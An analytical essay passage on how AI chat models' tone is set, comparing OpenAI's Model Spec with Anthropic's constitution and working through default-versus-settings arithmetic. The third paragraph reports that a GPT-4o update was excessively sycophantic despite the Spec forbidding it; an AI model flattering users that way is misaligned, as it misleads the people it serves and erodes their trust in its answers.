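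In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI also removed references to kindness and loving humanity, as if these were matters of style. The objection has some merit, because a model can act kindly in a flat tone, for example by warning someone about a mistake. But training a model to show kindness may teach it to use kind phrases instead of acting kindly, and users have complained about this.

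Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which emphasises character and virtue. A character-based approach could help a model choose a suitable tone in situations that no rule covers. However, outsiders can check specific rules more easily, for example by counting emojis, whereas people will disagree about whether a reply shows good character.

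Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was excessively sycophantic even though the Spec prohibited sycophancy. In OpenAI's tests against an earlier version of the Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, which covers much more than tone. OpenAI still says its models don't fully reflect the Spec.

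### One default or a choice

A company can look for one tone that suits nearly everyone, or let users choose. The main argument for concentrating on the default is that most people never change it. OpenAI adds that defaults let people know what to expect without writing their own instructions. The effect of a setting is easy to estimate:

share with an unwanted tone = share who dislike the default × share of those who never change it

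Suppose 60% of users prefer a warm tone and 40% a plain one, and nine out of ten in each group never change the settings. A warm default leaves 36% of users with a tone they don't want, and a plain default leaves 54%. Without any settings, the figures would be 40% and 60%, so the choice of default matters much more than offering settings. This count treats every mismatch as equally bad, but a user who misses a friendly opening loses less than one who feels patronised every day.

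The argument for letting users choose a chat model's tone is that no default can satisfy both those who want warmth and those who don't. Users complained when ChatGPT became cooler, and again when it became warmer. Someone recovering from an illness may want warmth that a programmer would find tiresome, and one person may want different tones on different days.

The model could also infer the tone from context, as the Spec allows, which would help people who never open the settings. But ChatGPT has misjudged users' feelings before, telling calm users to take a breath, so it is safer for the model to adapt to how a user writes than to guess how they feel.

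A restrained default with an obvious way to make it warmer seems best. Users who want more warmth can notice that it's missing and ask for it, but they may not know when a summary is more sensational than its source. A plain default also seems less likely to reduce accuracy, since models trained to be cold mostly stayed as accurate as before. Users who choose a warmer setting may think they are changing only the tone. If it also makes the model wrong more often, the company should measure how much more often and tell users when they choose it.
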